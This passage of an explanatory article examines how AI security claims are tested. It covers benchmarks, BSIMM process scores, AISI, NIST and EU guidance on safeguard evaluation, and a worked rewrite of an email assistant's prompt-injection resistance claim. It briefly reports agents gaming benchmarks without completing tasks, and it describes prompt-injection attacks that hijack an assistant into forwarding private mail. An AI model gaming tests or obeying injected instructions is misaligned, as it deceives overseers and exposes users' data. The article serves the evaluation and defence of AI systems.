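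BIML has even less faith in benchmarks than in red-teaming. It cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, in which programs got near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing a single task. It also warns against confusing tests of how well a model finds vulnerabilities in other people's software with tests of the model's own security, because a model that does well on the first may still be easy to hijack.

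Building security in can work for AI. CaMeL rules out a whole class of prompt injections by having an agent plan before it reads outside data. But some of what helped secure software is hard to repeat with AI. Reading source code helped because people can understand it, and nobody can read a language model's parameters in the same way. The Hackers' Almanack compares the parameters to a compiled program, which is meant for machines to read.

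### Do good processes prevent breaches?

BIML's example of a process standard is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which McGraw helped create in 2008. If companies that scored well on BSIMM had fewer break-ins, BIML would have a strong case for judging AI companies by their processes too.

BSIMM assessors interview about 20 people at a company and record which items on a list of security activities the company carries out. The list includes reviewing the code of every project and having outsiders attempt to break in. An assessment takes roughly a month of a consultant's time. The latest edition covers 111 organisations and lists 128 activities, according to Black Duck (2026), the company that now publishes it.

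The list describes what companies do, and McGraw never claimed that it measured the results. In an interview, Sobel and McGraw (2010) discussed the first 30 companies, which between them carried out 109 activities. McGraw compared the project to visiting one jungle after another and noticing that monkeys eat bananas. He said nobody could measure software security directly, so the project had to "retreat" to counting activities that he believed led to better software. He also said it had no direct way to measure how effective any one activity was. Yet earlier in the same interview he said the project had shown "what actually works in software security", a claim the data could not support.

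Eleven years later, the data still could not show whether security activities prevented breaches. *Infiltrating Security into Development* (Weir, Migues and colleagues, 2021) analysed 322 assessments of 211 companies. The data included basic facts about each company, such as its industry and number of developers, and the activities it carried out, but no record of breaches.

Weir and colleagues nonetheless reasoned that the most popular activities were probably the most valuable. Popularity is weak evidence of value, as the long use of compulsory password changes shows. Their own paper cites research that found preventing flaws more cost-effective than dealing with them later, yet only two of the 12 most popular activities were preventive. The companies also disagreed about what was worth doing. Compulsory code review for all projects was among the five activities they most often took up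 between assessments, and also among the five they most often dropped.

Recent editions have the same limitation. Black Duck reports a 12% increase in companies that rank risks to decide where it is safe to use code written by language models. The increase doesn't show whether those rankings are any good.

Evidence from outside BSIMM is mixed. Weir and colleagues describe a study of 2,386 healthcare organisations in which Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson found that security spending before an incident was associated with fewer later failures than spending after one. Of these studies, this one comes closest to linking process to breaches. But organisations that spend early may also be better run in other ways, and the study did not use BSIMM scores.

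The OpenSSF Scorecard automatically rates open-source projects on whether they follow practices such as code review. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (2025) found that JavaScript packages with higher overall scores had fewer open vulnerabilities and were quicker to update the packages they depended on. For individual practices, the direction of the effect depended on the outcome measured. An earlier analysis of JavaScript and Python packages found the opposite for overall scores: packages that scored higher had more reported vulnerabilities, though the practices explained only about a tenth of the variation. Perhaps well-run projects attract more people who look for flaws and report them. Counts of reported vulnerabilities also don't measure how often software is breached.

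Nobody seems to have shown that a high BSIMM score reduces breaches, but even a real effect would be hard to detect. Suppose 10% of low-scoring companies have a serious breach each year and 5% of high-scoring ones do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need about 430 companies in each group, and would have to persuade all of them to disclose their breaches. BSIMM covers only 111 companies, and its assessors have signed agreements that prevent them from sharing the data.

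BIML's case is therefore weaker than it first appears. It is right that no test result measures how secure a system is, but a list of good practices doesn't measure that either. Process scores have been tested less directly than many of the defences in this field, because an outsider can attack a filter and count the successes, but nobody can run a comparable experiment on a company's development process. Processes still matter for things that no attack on the finished product would reveal, such as whether the developer would notice a new jailbreak and how quickly it would respond.

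### What official guidance requires

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, combines parts of all these approaches. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from early 2025, describes five steps for evaluating safeguards against misuse.

1. The developer states what the safeguards have to achieve, and preferably which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out.
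2. The developer lists its safeguards. Some keep dangerous people from getting access, some stop them from getting harmful answers once they have it, and some keep the other safeguards working over time. Protection against theft of the model is outside the scope.
3. The developer collects evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. Third parties should either gather some of this evidence or check it.
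4. The developer plans regular reassessments, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks.
5. The developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and writes down why. AISI suggests showing this justification to outside reviewers and perhaps publishing a redacted version.

The first step is probably the most useful, because it gives the later evidence something to support or refute. The third depends heavily on which evidence the developer chooses, since AISI accepts several kinds, including red-teaming, automated attacks and static tests on existing datasets. A developer that ran only static tests could be badly misled, as the agent-hijacking test showed.

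A later example, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, shows how to use such results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case addresses part of BIML's objection because it can include facts about a system's design and maintenance as well as test scores.

In the 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev and colleagues define kinds of attack, sort attackers by their goals, abilities and knowledge, and warn that new defences need testing against strong adaptive attacks. They do not set out a procedure for companies to follow.

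The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models is more detailed. Its safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most capable models, which the EU considers a "systemic risk". It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation.

| | AISI's principles | NIST's taxonomy | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
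| Threat model | Developer states the requirements, attackers and assumptions | Classifies attackers by goals, abilities and knowledge | Developer works out how each systemic risk could lead to harm |
| Attacker's access | Getting into the system and misusing it, but not stealing the model | Everything from full knowledge to queries alone | Testers get adequate access, if appropriate to versions with few safeguards |
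| Adaptation | Red-teaming, automated attacks and static tests all count as evidence | Strong adaptive attacks on new defences | Tests of how far attackers can get around the safeguards |
| Independence | Third parties gather or review evidence | No rule | Outside evaluators, with some exceptions |
| Disclosure | Justification shared with reviewers, perhaps published in part | No rule | Report to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
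| Retesting | Regularly | No rule | Report updated after important changes, and every six months for a developer's most capable models |

The EU code has the strongest provisions on independence and retesting, though a developer can do without outside evaluators if it looks for qualified ones and finds none. NIST's document is the most explicit about adaptive attacks but leaves everything else for the reader to decide. None of the three could set a general rule for how long testers should keep trying, because that depends on the attacker the developer is worried about.

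The AISI and NIST documents and the EU code are all voluntary, but the code explains how to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2025 the act has required developers of these models to carry out and document adversarial testing, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce this with fines. A developer can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but then has to show another way that it complies with the act.

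American policy changed direction when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing what the most advanced models can do. Such tests measure a model's abilities, not whether its safeguards work, and outsiders cannot check classified results.

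Axios also reported that Anthropic was developing a shared jailbreak benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. It would account for how much harm a jailbreak could cause, not just whether one is possible. That would help with the problem of the automated judges counting harmless answers as successes.

### Rewriting a vague claim

Imagine a company that sells an AI assistant for email and advertises it like this:

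> Leading experts have extensively red-teamed our assistant, and it is highly resistant to prompt injection.

The advertisement's claim that the assistant is "highly resistant" is hard to refute with any observation. If someone hijacks the assistant, the company can say that "highly resistant" never meant immune. Herley and van Oorschot complained about such claims. The advertisement also leaves most of Feffer and colleagues' questions unanswered, including which version the experts attacked, how they were chosen, whether their resources matched a real attacker's, and what would have counted as failure.

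A better claim is much longer. (All the numbers are invented.)

> In October 2026 an outside security firm attacked version 4.2 of the assistant, with the same safeguards that customers have. The attacker in this test can send the user emails and wants the assistant to forward private messages to him. He knows how the safeguards work and can practise on his own account, but cannot see the user's account or the company's servers. The firm chose 60 tasks without consulting the company. Ten testers spent 600 hours inventing attacks and adjusting them to the assistant's responses. An attack succeeded if at least one of 25 emails worked. The testers succeeded on six of the 60 tasks, and on 51 with the safeguards switched off. The company had promised beforehand to withdraw this version if they succeeded on more than nine. The assistant completed 352 of 400 ordinary tasks with the safeguards and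 364 without them. The test did not cover instructions hidden in images, or attackers with a copy of the model. The firm will repeat the test after every major change and at least every three months, and will publish the results whatever they are. It will describe the successful attacks publicly 90 days after reporting them to the company.

The 51 successes without safeguards show that the testers knew how to attack such an assistant, a check in keeping with the 2019 checklist. The 400 ordinary tasks show that the safeguards did not work simply by making the assistant useless. Allowing 25 emails permitted repeated attempts, as in the agent-hijacking test.

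Six successes in 60 is a rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%. The company's limit of nine tasks is 15%, so the true rate could be over the limit even though the assistant passed. If the company required the whole interval to lie below 15%, the assistant would pass only if the testers succeeded on three tasks or fewer. The interval also applies only to tasks like the ones the firm chose.

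A small company may not be able to afford 600 hours of expert work every three months. It could test ten tasks instead of 60 and still make an honest claim, as long as it reports the numbers. One success in ten is also a rate of 10%, but the interval runs from less than 1% to about 45%.

Other people can now check the claim. If a second team gets the same access, spends the same time and succeeds on 30 of the 60 tasks, the company will have to explain the difference or withdraw the claim. Customers can also see when the result is out of date.

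The company could make a stronger claim by changing the product. For example, it could add a few lines of ordinary code, outside the language model, that block forwarding to any address the user has not approved. The wording of an email cannot change how that code behaves. Testers would still need to check whether an attacker could trick the user into approving his address, or get the assistant to leak the messages some other way.
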